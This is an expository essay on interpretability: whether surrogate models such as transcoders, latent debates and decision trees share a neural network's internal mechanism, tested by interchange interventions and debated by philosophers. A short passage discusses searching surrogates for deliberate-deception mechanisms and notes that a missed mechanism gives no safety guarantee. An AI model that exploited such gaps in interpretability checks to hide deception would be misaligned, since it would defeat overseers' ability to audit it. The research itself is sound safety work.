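A sparse model can also help people predict a dense model's behaviour without a bridge. One sparse model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to omit the second bracket in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. This suggests that they average too, though other mechanisms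 could also get worse with length.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) strengthens the case that weight-sparse models are readable by finding that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. The main obstacle is computation, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability. The OpenAI researchers consider it infeasible to interpret a leading model fully this way.

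### A debate inside a language model

Latent Debate, the surrogate that treats a language model's hidden activations as arguments for and against a statement, is also meant to match the model's internals. Chen and colleagues write the model as M(x) = (h(x), y(x)), where h is its internal structure and y its output. A structured surrogate S(x) = (ĥ(x), ŷ(x)) should approximate both h and y.

To build it, they take the last few tokens of the prompt and read off, at each layer except the last, how strongly the activations favour the word "True" over "False". Each reading becomes an argument with an initial strength τ between −1 and 1. Arguments influence one another from left to right within a layer, and the rightmost argument in each layer influences the rightmost one in the next. If the incoming strengths add up to E, the argument's final strength is

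σ = tanh(E) + τ·(1 − tanh|E|).

For example, an argument that starts at 0.4, on the "True" side, and receives −0.5 ends at about −0.25, on the "False" side. The sign of the last argument gives the verdict.

The debate's initial strengths come from the model, but Chen and colleagues chose its connections and formula. Their main test of faithfulness is how often the debate's output matches the model's, and this test can favour a less realistic structure. In a transformer, the residual stream carries every position's activations directly from one layer to the next, but the debate includes these links only at the last position. Adding the missing links reduced its agreement with the model from 84% to 59%, averaged over six sets of questions.

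Chen and colleagues also tested another way of reading the activations. The original method applies the model's final word-prediction step to each layer, while the alternative uses a translation trained to make each layer's reading resemble the final one. On three sets of questions, the alternative raised agreement from 87% to 93%. But the debate's score for revealing when the model's answer was false fell from 87 to 67, where guessing scores 50. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training may have distorted information in the middle layers. They also acknowledge that the debate is not significantly more faithful than simpler methods, such as reading the answer from a single layer.

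### When the surrogate lacks a mechanism

If a safety researcher searches a replacement model for a mechanism that produces deliberate deception and finds none, that doesn't mean the original model has passed the test, according to Barez and colleagues. The researcher can say only that the search did not find the mechanism in the replacement model, which Barez and colleagues call far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

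A surrogate can lack one of the network's mechanisms for several reasons. A cross-layer transcoder may have absorbed the mechanism into a shortcut, or the mechanism may run through attention, which transcoders for MLPs do not model. It may also lie in the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, disguised by scrambled letters, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was unexplained error, so they could not trace the refusal back to its source. A transcoder can also score well without any feature for a rare mechanism, because omitting one that operates on one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average error.

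*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* makes a milder form of the inference. The researchers found no circuits of a certain kind in the smallest of four language models, and they argue that the quality of the transcoders cannot explain this because the replacement model agreed so closely with the original. High agreement does make a crude failure of the transcoders less likely. But the original model could still have such a circuit while the transcoders reach the same tokens without it, as the one-step lookup does for the Boolean network.

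Barez and colleagues suggest training surrogates to respond to internal interventions as the network does. They also propose looking for a theorem that limits how much the internal computations of a network and its surrogate can differ at a given reconstruction error. The uniqueness theorems for tanh networks do not give such a limit, because they apply only when two networks agree exactly.

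## Testing for a shared mechanism by intervention

A transcoder can match a network closely at every layer and still work differently, so a surrogate's steps need a separate test. Anyone with the network's weights can run this test by changing one of the network's internal values and comparing the result with the surrogate's prediction.

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z. A left-first surrogate computes x + y and then adds z. A right-first surrogate computes y + z and then adds x. Both always give the right total, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Recording the network's activations is not enough either, because a unit whose activation always equals x + y might have no effect on the output. To find out whether the network uses x + y, a researcher has to give that unit a value that doesn't fit the current input and see whether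 the total changes to match.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The usual way to do this is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains with the same three-number task. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of the unit under test. She then runs the network on a second input, the base, but replaces that unit's activation with the recorded one.

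Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source. Without any intervention, the network outputs 6 for the base. If the unit holds x + y, the intervention sets it to 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base's z, and the output is 12. If the unit holds y + z, the intervention sets it to 5 + 9 = 14, the network adds the base's x, and the output is 15. The left-first surrogate predicts 12 and the right-first one predicts 15, so the network's output can distinguish between them.

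A single swap can still mislead. The table adds two other possibilities and a second source, (4, 5, 6), the one Geiger and colleagues use.

| What the unit holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 15 | 12 |
| z alone | 12 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 6) cannot distinguish the two surrogates, because it raises x and z by the same amount. The source (4, 5, 9) distinguishes them but cannot distinguish x + y from z alone. Of the four possibilities, only x + y gives 12 with both sources.

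Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. It treats the surrogate and the network as two causal models of the same process, one coarse and one detailed. The surrogate is a constructive abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a separate group of units, and changing a variable always has the same effect as the corresponding change to its units. For a variable S and a group of units L, the requirement is

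surrogate(base, with S from source) = network(base, with L from source)

for every base and every source. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which this equation holds. If the adder's unit really holds x + y, the left-first surrogate scores 100%. The right-first surrogate's claim that the unit holds y + z scores only 6.7%, because its predictions are right only when x and z change by the same amount.

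A network can give the right output for every input and still fail some intervention tests of whether it shares a causal model's mechanism. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four inputs to a logical task. The proposed causal model has two intermediate variables, and swapping each of them between all 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests. The network's output matched the causal model's on 26 of them, or 81.25%.

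Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a language model, after training it to judge how two sentences relate logically. BERT scored 88% on a hard test, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 46%. The proposed surrogate was a tree-shaped procedure that compares matching phrases and combines the results. Researchers rarely find a perfect match in a network trained on a task like this, so the team tried all one million swaps between 1,000 sentence pairs and looked for the largest subset of pairs within which every swap agreed with the surrogate. For almost every step of the tree, they found a sizeable subset in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM.

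The same experiment shows how much intervention adds to observation. Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, which are small models that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes could recover the relation between two phrases from nearly every place the researchers examined in BERT, but swaps showed that only a few of those places stored it in a way that affected the answer.

### Counting the explanations that pass

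Passing an intervention test would settle how a network works only if rival explanations failed it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do by listing the rivals. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the recorded activations. Separately, they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for mappings from each to the network's units with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

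| Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits that give the right outputs by themselves | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Mappings that pass every interchange intervention | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect mappings. The last figure might well have been higher if the researchers had tried more than two.

For another XOR network, they wrote out 56 formulas and tested them all. Only four had a perfect mapping, so the interventions eliminated most of the candidates. Two of the four differ only in which value of each unit counts as true. A pair of units computes "A or B" and "not both" under one formula, and "neither" and "both" under the other. But each of these formulas also has two perfect mappings, which place one of its steps in different units, so there is a real ambiguity about where the network computes that step.

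As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

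These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the candidate explanations in a large one. Still, the result means we can't assume by default that an explanation that passes is the only one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related general point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is.

### How much freedom the mapping should have

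Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units, so researchers usually change coordinates before swapping activations. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. This can reveal a variable that the network spreads over many units. But the search optimizes the mapping to make the surrogate pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when the search has more freedom.

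With complete freedom it is worth nothing, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- The activations at every layer still identify the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
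- The network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a one-to-one mapping of the network's activations under which every interchange intervention agrees with the algorithm.

In the adder, for example, if a layer's activations identify x, y and z, a complicated enough mapping can compute x + y itself and give the sum as a coordinate, even if the network, unlike the surrogate, never adds x to y. After the swap, the mapping only has to return activations that make the network output 12.

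Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible mappings to see whether this happens in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and the model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. A flexible mapping aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia language models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. Linear mappings scored almost perfectly only in a fully trained model, and their score during training roughly followed the model's performance.

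The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In a different task, no mapping the researchers trained scored far above 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying its first input. The flexible mapping also scored poorly on test sentences about giving when they contained names absent from training.

One response is to allow only simple mappings. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear ones for this reason. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever any mapping works, because the mapping lets someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such claim explains much. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. For example,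 if a child compares a pair of shapes and a pair of faces by judging "same" or "different", the explanation should still hold when arrows replace the faces. They think a mapping that is foreign to how the system works is unlikely to give such predictions, and they expect the right restriction on mappings to vary with the system and the task.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings have a weakness too. A linear mapping can join two unrelated directions in a network so that they look like one variable. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and 1 if it is about a woman, and later layers ignore it. The second, n, makes the next verb plural if it is above zero. "The man" and "The woman" are both singular, so n is −1 for both.

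Copying g from the woman's sentence into the man's has no effect on the verb. But a linear mapping can instead use the coordinates p = g and q = n − 2g, which are −1 and 1 for the man's sentence. Copying p from the woman's sentence sets it to 1, and holding q at 1 then raises n from −1 to 3. The verb becomes plural, as if the network chose verbs by gender.

The researchers found such a mapping in a real Pythia model, and its effect held on test sentences not used in training. They then examined a more plausible claim, that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations alone. A rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates produced the predicted answers, but removing those two dimensions from the layer lowered the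 model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The small drop is strong evidence that the model does not use this carry variable, but it is not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The parasitic mappings passed on held-out examples, so neither restricting mappings to linear ones nor testing on new data fully guards against them. Plotting the two coordinates exposed them. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controls the verb, ordinary sentences already lie in the region that produces their verb. In the parasitic cases, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output.

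### Different circuits, same computation

Méloux and colleagues count two circuits as rivals if they use different parts of the network, which may overstate the disagreement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a control condition with a natural mix. They used an automated method to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all.

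The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but other results suggest that the models handle rare and common tokens by a shared mechanism. Connections found in just one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, so later parts of the model could use an internal value from a rare token in place of one from a common token. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. The search seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections each time, so different connections alone don't show that the mechanisms differ.

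A negative result like this is informative only to the extent that the test can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, directly removing components had already confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the method detected the difference. The method could still miss very small effects on accuracy, or specialisation inside a component.

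The copying circuits therefore share a mechanism at the level of components and what they pass on, though their lists of connections differ. Some of the multiplicity in the toy networks may be harmless in the same way, but not all of it can be, because some of the XOR formulas that passed have extra intermediate steps.

The result also depended on how strictly the researchers isolated a circuit. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only those the search had selected, the circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. This looser test hid the fact that many different sets of connections perform the same function.

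In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found that different interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same group of neurons. A small Qwen model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. By the usual standards, they appeared to be part of how the model recalls capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed.

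The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions and far from zero. Zeroing them therefore removed something the model relies on in general, and there was no evidence that it concerned Paris or Stockholm. An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces on real inputs, so it is a better test of what information a unit carries.

In a second experiment, three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character alone into the model's run on the two-step question. The models then began their answer with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, and never did so when the neurons were chosen at random. Since 12 neurons have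 only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test all of them. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group could change it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

Such alternatives were more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, which suggests that some of them changed the answer only because the decision was already close. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from transferring "Simba". The experiments are small, and each used only one random comparison group per question.

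### What calibrating a surrogate's internals would involve

Researchers have no agreed way to calibrate a surrogate's internals, but these studies together suggest four requirements: a mapping fixed in advance, interventions held out from the fitting, a stated range of inputs, and the same test for rival surrogates. Researchers have tried each of these to some extent, but none of these studies proposes all four together.

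The bank's loan network can illustrate this. Suppose the analysts believe that the network checks the debt share separately from missed payments, as their tree does. They would name the units, or the direction in the activations, that hold the result of the debt check. Under a rival surrogate that gives the same verdict on every application, those units instead combine both checks into a single verdict on risk. The analysts take as the base an applicant with low debts and a clean payment record, and as the source one with low debts and three missed payments. The tree predicts that the network will still approve the base applicant after the swap, because the source's debts are also low, while the rival predicts a rejection.

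Analysts who fixed the mapping in advance would be like the engineer who matches the coil to the mass before choosing the coil's size. Most researchers instead search for the mapping. Geiger, Lu and colleagues limited beforehand which places in BERT they would consider for each variable, then kept the best one. Yavuz used one version of a question to choose each group of neurons, then kept that choice fixed when trying other versions. A search is acceptable if it uses a restricted kind of mapping and ends before the test begins, but there must be a reason for the restriction besides letting the preferred surrogate pass.

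Held-out interventions should differ from the fitted ones in kind as well as in content. Testing on new names exposed the flexible mappings for the Juana and Kristi task, but testing on new sentences did not expose the parasitic ones. The analysts might instead fit their mapping on swaps of the debt check alone and test it on swaps that change the debt and payment checks together. It is also useful to remove the supposed variable and check whether ordinary performance drops, and to replace it with values from other real inputs. Continuing to choose new tests as results come in increases the risk of a false pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the statistical side of this problem.

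The range matters because a mapping can hold for some inputs and fail for others. One way to state the range is to give the sets of BERT examples within which every swap agreed. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work that goes further by using variables located with linear mappings to predict a model's behaviour on altered tasks. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. In the bank example, passing the test on applicants whose debts take 10% to 60% of their income would not show that the mapping holds for someone at 90%.

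Testing the tree against rival surrogates is the hardest requirement to meet in a large network. Méloux and colleagues could test all 56 of their XOR formulas, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested untrained models, which should have failed. The analysts can add such controls, including a network deliberately trained to combine the two checks, to see whether their test detects this. But they cannot list every surrogate that gives the same verdicts, so a pass would show only that the tree did better than the alternatives they tested.

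## Whether a surrogate can explain without sharing the mechanism

Few researchers have run intervention tests on a surrogate, and outsiders cannot run them on a closed model. Several philosophers argue that a surrogate might explain a network even if it failed these tests. Scientists often explain with models they know to be false in certain ways, as when they use the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, to explain why a balloon swells as it rises. Whether the bank's decision tree can explain its network in a similar way depends on what the tree leaves out and what the applicant wants explained.

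### Rudin's objection to the word "explanation"

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to stop calling surrogates explanations. Part of the argument is a dilemma:

1. A surrogate either agrees with the network completely or disagrees with it somewhere.
2. If it agrees completely, it is the original model. People can read it, so they do not need the network.
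3. If it disagrees somewhere, it misrepresents the network there, and users cannot be sure when they are relying on an error.
4. So a surrogate is either unnecessary or untrustworthy.

Line 2 does not distinguish agreement in outputs from agreement in mechanism. If the bank found a short tree that matched its network's decision on every possible application, it could use the tree instead of the network. But the two would still compute those decisions differently, just as insertion sort and merge sort produce the same sorted list by different steps. Anyone who wanted to know how the network would respond to further training would still have to study the network. Line 3 is less worrying for a single applicant, because the bank can run both models on that application and see whether they agree. Even if both reject the applicant, though, they may do so for different reasons.

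Rudin considers this last problem the more important one. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If COMPAS's scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear model can't fully account for age, and race may predict part of what is left over.

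The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 applicants rent their homes and 5,000 own them, and the network rejects anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, which is true of 4,500 renters and 500 owners. The rule "reject renters" agrees with the network on 90% of applicants, although the network ignores housing. The analysts can expose the mistake by changing "rents" to "owns" on a rejected application and finding that the decision stays the same. Outsiders who have only a proprietary model's past scores cannot run this test.

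Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and recommends using readable models from the start. A list of three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her recommendation is good advice for a bank with a choice of models, but it doesn't settle what someone can learn from a surrogate for a network already in use.

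### Surrogates as idealisations

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended LIME and similar methods by comparing them to idealised scientific models. An idealisation is an intentional distortion, such as the assumption that gas molecules do not interact. Fleisher accepts that a surrogate computes something different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, but denies that these faults prevent understanding, because successful scientific models have them too. He argues that surrogates also share three benefits of idealisation. They are simple enough to grasp, they show which inputs make no important difference, and they focus attention on one causal pattern, for example that high debt was the main reason an application was rejected.

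The gas example shows that a distortion can be harmless under some conditions and not others. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is temperature and R is a constant. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 77 °C in a 25-litre tank, it gives a pressure of 1.149 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives 1.145. For the same gas at the same temperature in a half-litre tank, the two equations give 57.4 and 48.4 atmospheres. A physicist can therefore ignore the interactions only in the larger tank.

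Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows only that surrogates have the same aims as successful idealisations, not that they achieve them. Physicists can check the ideal gas law against a more detailed theory, statistical mechanics, from which they can derive a longer equation with as many correction terms as they like. The corrections become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists know that what the law leaves out makes almost no difference under those conditions. The bank's analysts have no such derivation for the tree. A high fidelity score cannot replace one, since Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate scored 0.92 and still lost the network's advantage over a simple linear model.

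A defender of surrogates could answer that scientists, too, often trust an idealised model because its predictions succeed, without any independent view of its target. Predictive success is a fair reason to trust the loan tree about what would change a decision, but it doesn't support claims about the network's intermediate steps, because the tree predicts only decisions.

### When a simplification misleads

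Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone does not disqualify a surrogate, and contrasts the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the Dutch model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the limit. Both models contain deliberate falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something relevant to the question it was used to answer.

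To tell the two cases apart, Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into two possible tests for surrogates:

map: surrogate(x) = network(x) for every input x

elimination: network(X without Y) = network(X) for every set Y of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant

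Here X is the full set of features in one application. A weaker version of either test requires its condition to hold only with some minimum probability. The map test requires perfect fidelity but doesn't check which features the surrogate uses. The elimination test does check those features, but someone has to repeat it for each decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that carried it out.

Carrying it out requires a decision about what "without" means, because a network needs some value for every input. Suppose the network approves applicants who score at least 30, and the score is

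60 − (debt payments as a percentage of income) + 2 × (years in current job).

An applicant whose debts take 45% of income and who has been in the same job for 6 years scores 27, and the network rejects the application. The tree also rejects it, but based on the debt share alone, so it treats years in the job as irrelevant. If the analysts replace the 6 years with 0, the score falls to 15, the decision stays the same, and the tree passes. If they use 10 years instead, the score rises to 35, the decision changes, and the tree fails. Requiring the decision to stay the same for every plausible value is therefore a safer test. Even passing both tests for every applicant would show only which features matter and what decisions follow, because both tests use only inputs and outputs.

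Whether an omission misleads also depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant may want to know why the network rejected the application, or what to do to get a loan next time. If age counted most against the applicant, advice on what to change has to leave out the main reason. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the bank presents the advice as such and not as the reason for the decision.

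Good advice also requires knowledge of the world beyond the network. Suppose the applicant earns 2,000 a month and pays 900 of it towards debts. The network would approve the same application with an income of 2,400, because the debt share would be 37.5% and the score 34.5. But if the applicant gets that income by changing jobs, the years in the current job fall to zero and the score is 22.5, which is lower than before. Advice based on a surrogate that describes the network perfectly could therefore still be bad for this applicant.

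The bank could deceive applicants without intending to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional from unintentional deception, and traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, cognitive biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to trust systems that seem transparent, which leaves them vulnerable even to explanations that follow best practice. They demonstrated the problem in a user study. A clear diagram of a tree could therefore make the problem worse if applicants mistake its branches for the network's steps.

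Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and methods that suggest changes to an application often fail as minimal idealisations. One remedy is to use several imperfect surrogates together, as chemists use two theories of chemical bonding whose assumptions conflict. This could help an engineer audit a network, but the engineer would need a rule for weighing surrogates that disagree. Several explanations at once may also confuse an applicant.

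### Toy models and understanding through use

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also thinks that simple surrogates provide understanding, but denies that they are idealisations of either standard type. Physicists use Galilean idealisations to make a hard problem manageable, and hope to restore the missing detail later. Restoring it all to a surrogate would only reproduce the unreadable network. Aristotelian idealisations, which include Strevens's, keep the true causes that made a difference and drop the rest. Páez argues that surrogates aren't Aristotelian either, because analysts can usually fit many equally accurate trees with different features and weights to the same model.

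Páez therefore compares surrogates to toy models, the very simple models scientists use to get an elementary grasp of something complicated. On this view, a surrogate is a tool, and its value depends on what people can do with it. Someone understands a network as a whole if they can work out what it would do in different circumstances and use that knowledge for their own purposes. A toy surrogate has to approximate the network reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people can work with it. In one of Páez's examples, researchers extracted a single decision tree from a random forest (a large collection of trees) that predicted diabetes risk. Participants in a study used the extracted tree to work out what would change a prediction and to find high-risk groups. They answered more questions about those groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. User studies are less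 common than they should be. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included one.

This view has a problem, because a tool can be useful and still misrepresent its target. If two trees predict the network equally well but test different features, people could use either successfully, but the trees can't both describe the network's steps. Páez avoids this problem by claiming only that a toy surrogate helps people understand what the network computes, not the algorithm it uses. Two trees with the same outputs are compatible as descriptions of what the network computes. They conflict only when someone reads their branches as the network's sequence of operations.

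Páez attributes the existence of many equally good surrogates to the lack of a known ground truth for them to match. That seems too strong, because the network itself is the ground truth for both its outputs and its steps, and analysts can run it on any input where two surrogate trees disagree. Several trees fit because each only approximates the network and because different steps can produce the same outputs, but neither reason implies that there is no fact about how the network works.

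Surrogates that draw on a network's activations can also be useful before anyone knows whether they are right about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues used features of their surrogate, called latent debate, to predict when a language model's true-or-false answers were wrong. Strong disagreement between the debate's arguments in the middle layers was the best warning sign.

### How a network could work and how it does work

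Sullivan's earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happens. To study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its neighbours of its own type. After several rounds the board was segregated. This showed that mild individual preferences could segregate a city even without institutional racism, but it didn't show that they had done so in any real city. Researchers found some limited evidence of that only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

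Sullivan's paper is mostly about using networks to understand the world, and she argues that link uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to this than the networks' opacity. She compares two image classifiers that are equally hard to interpret. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. The other was given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man from dating websites, and identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the classifier also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, so its accuracy was poor evidence for the theory.

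Opacity matters more when the question is how a model itself works. Sullivan illustrates this with two programs that calculate factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. One writes out all the multiplications before doing any of them, while the other keeps a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. A climate scientist who needs a factorial can ignore the difference, but an engineer who wants to inspect the calculation partway through can't, because only the second program has a partial result from the start.

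A surrogate's target is the network, so a question about mechanism is always of the engineer's type. On Sullivan's distinction, the loan tree explains at most how the network could reach its decisions. To show how the network does reach them, the analysts would need evidence that the tree's tests map onto the network's activations, which is the kind of mapping Kaplan and Craver require.

Even the claim that the tree could explain the network may be too strong. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) argues that Sullivan overstates how far machine learning models provide possible explanations of the world. Jensen sees them as phenomenological models, which capture real dependencies in the data but leave open the causal mechanism behind them, a gap she calls "mechanism uncertainty". She is writing about networks as models of the world, but the description also fits a tree as a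 model of a network. The analysts have good evidence that the tree's outputs match the network's, but they have not shown that a network of this design would naturally compute anything like the tree's tests, let alone that this one does.

Philosophers have no general rule for when a conclusion about a surrogate also holds for its target. *Surrogative reasoning in the sciences* (El Skaf, Felline and colleagues, 2024) surveys the question and describes it as unsettled. The dispute over fluid analogues of black holes is one example. The survey also reports a distinction between valid and sound inferences. An inference is valid if someone has used the surrogate correctly, but it is still unsound if its conclusion is false of the target. Someone who reads "checks the debts first" off the loan tree has read the tree correctly, but may be wrong about the network.

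### Two claims about a rejected applicant

The applicant from the earlier example earns 2,000 a month, pays 900 of it towards debts and has missed no payments. The bank might say, "If your debt payments had been 700, we would have approved the loan." The tree supports this claim, because 700 is 35% of 2,000, below the tree's 40% threshold. The bank can also check the claim by running the network on the altered application. If the network approves it, the claim is true however the network works inside. The tree helped the bank choose which entry to change and by how much.

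As with any fitted model, the analysts have evidence for the tree only within the range of applications they tested. If everyone in that range had some debt, the tree is weak evidence of what the network would decide about someone with none, because the network might treat a missing credit history as a risk.

Now suppose the bank adds, "The network first computes your debt ratio." The tree's first test uses the ratio, but that doesn't show that the network computes it. Let D be the debt payments and I the income. A network could divide D by I and reject the application if the result is over 0.4. It could also reject the same applications by calculating the margin D − 0.4I and checking whether it is positive. A single unit can calculate this margin without division, by giving income a weight of −0.4.

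| Income | Debt payments | Ratio D/I | Margin D − 0.4I | Decision by either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 900 | 0.45 | 100 | reject |
| 2,000 | 700 | 0.35 | −100 | approve |
| 4,000 | 1,800 | 0.45 | 200 | reject |
| 4,500 | 1,900 | 0.42 | 100 | reject |

The two methods agree for every applicant with an income, because multiplying both sides of D/I > 0.4 by I gives D > 0.4I. The tree matches both perfectly, so it would not be evidence for the division however many more applications were tested.

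### What behaviour can show about internals

Outputs still carry some information about a network's internals, because they rule out any hypothesis that predicts different outputs. More detailed outputs rule out more hypotheses. Suppose the bank releases the network's scores as well as its decisions, and the scores equal the margins in the table. The applicants in the first and third rows have the same ratio but different scores, so the score can't depend on the ratio alone. The network could still compute the ratio, subtract 0.4 from it, and multiply the result by income. For the first applicant, that gives 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, the same score as before.

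A network's behaviour also shows that it carries whatever information its outputs depend on. The first two applicants in the table have the same income but receive different decisions. Their activations must differ at every layer, because later layers work only from what earlier ones pass on, so identical activations at any layer would lead to identical outputs. (If some connections skip a layer, the values they carry count too.) This reasoning doesn't require access to the weights, so it applies to closed models as long as the same input always produces the same output.

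It leaves open what form the information takes. The applicants in the first and last rows have different debt ratios but the same margin, so a network that kept only the margin would treat them identically from then on, and nobody could recover their ratios from its later layers. The network has to distinguish acceptable from excessive debt, but it doesn't have to preserve the ratio that the tree uses to do so.

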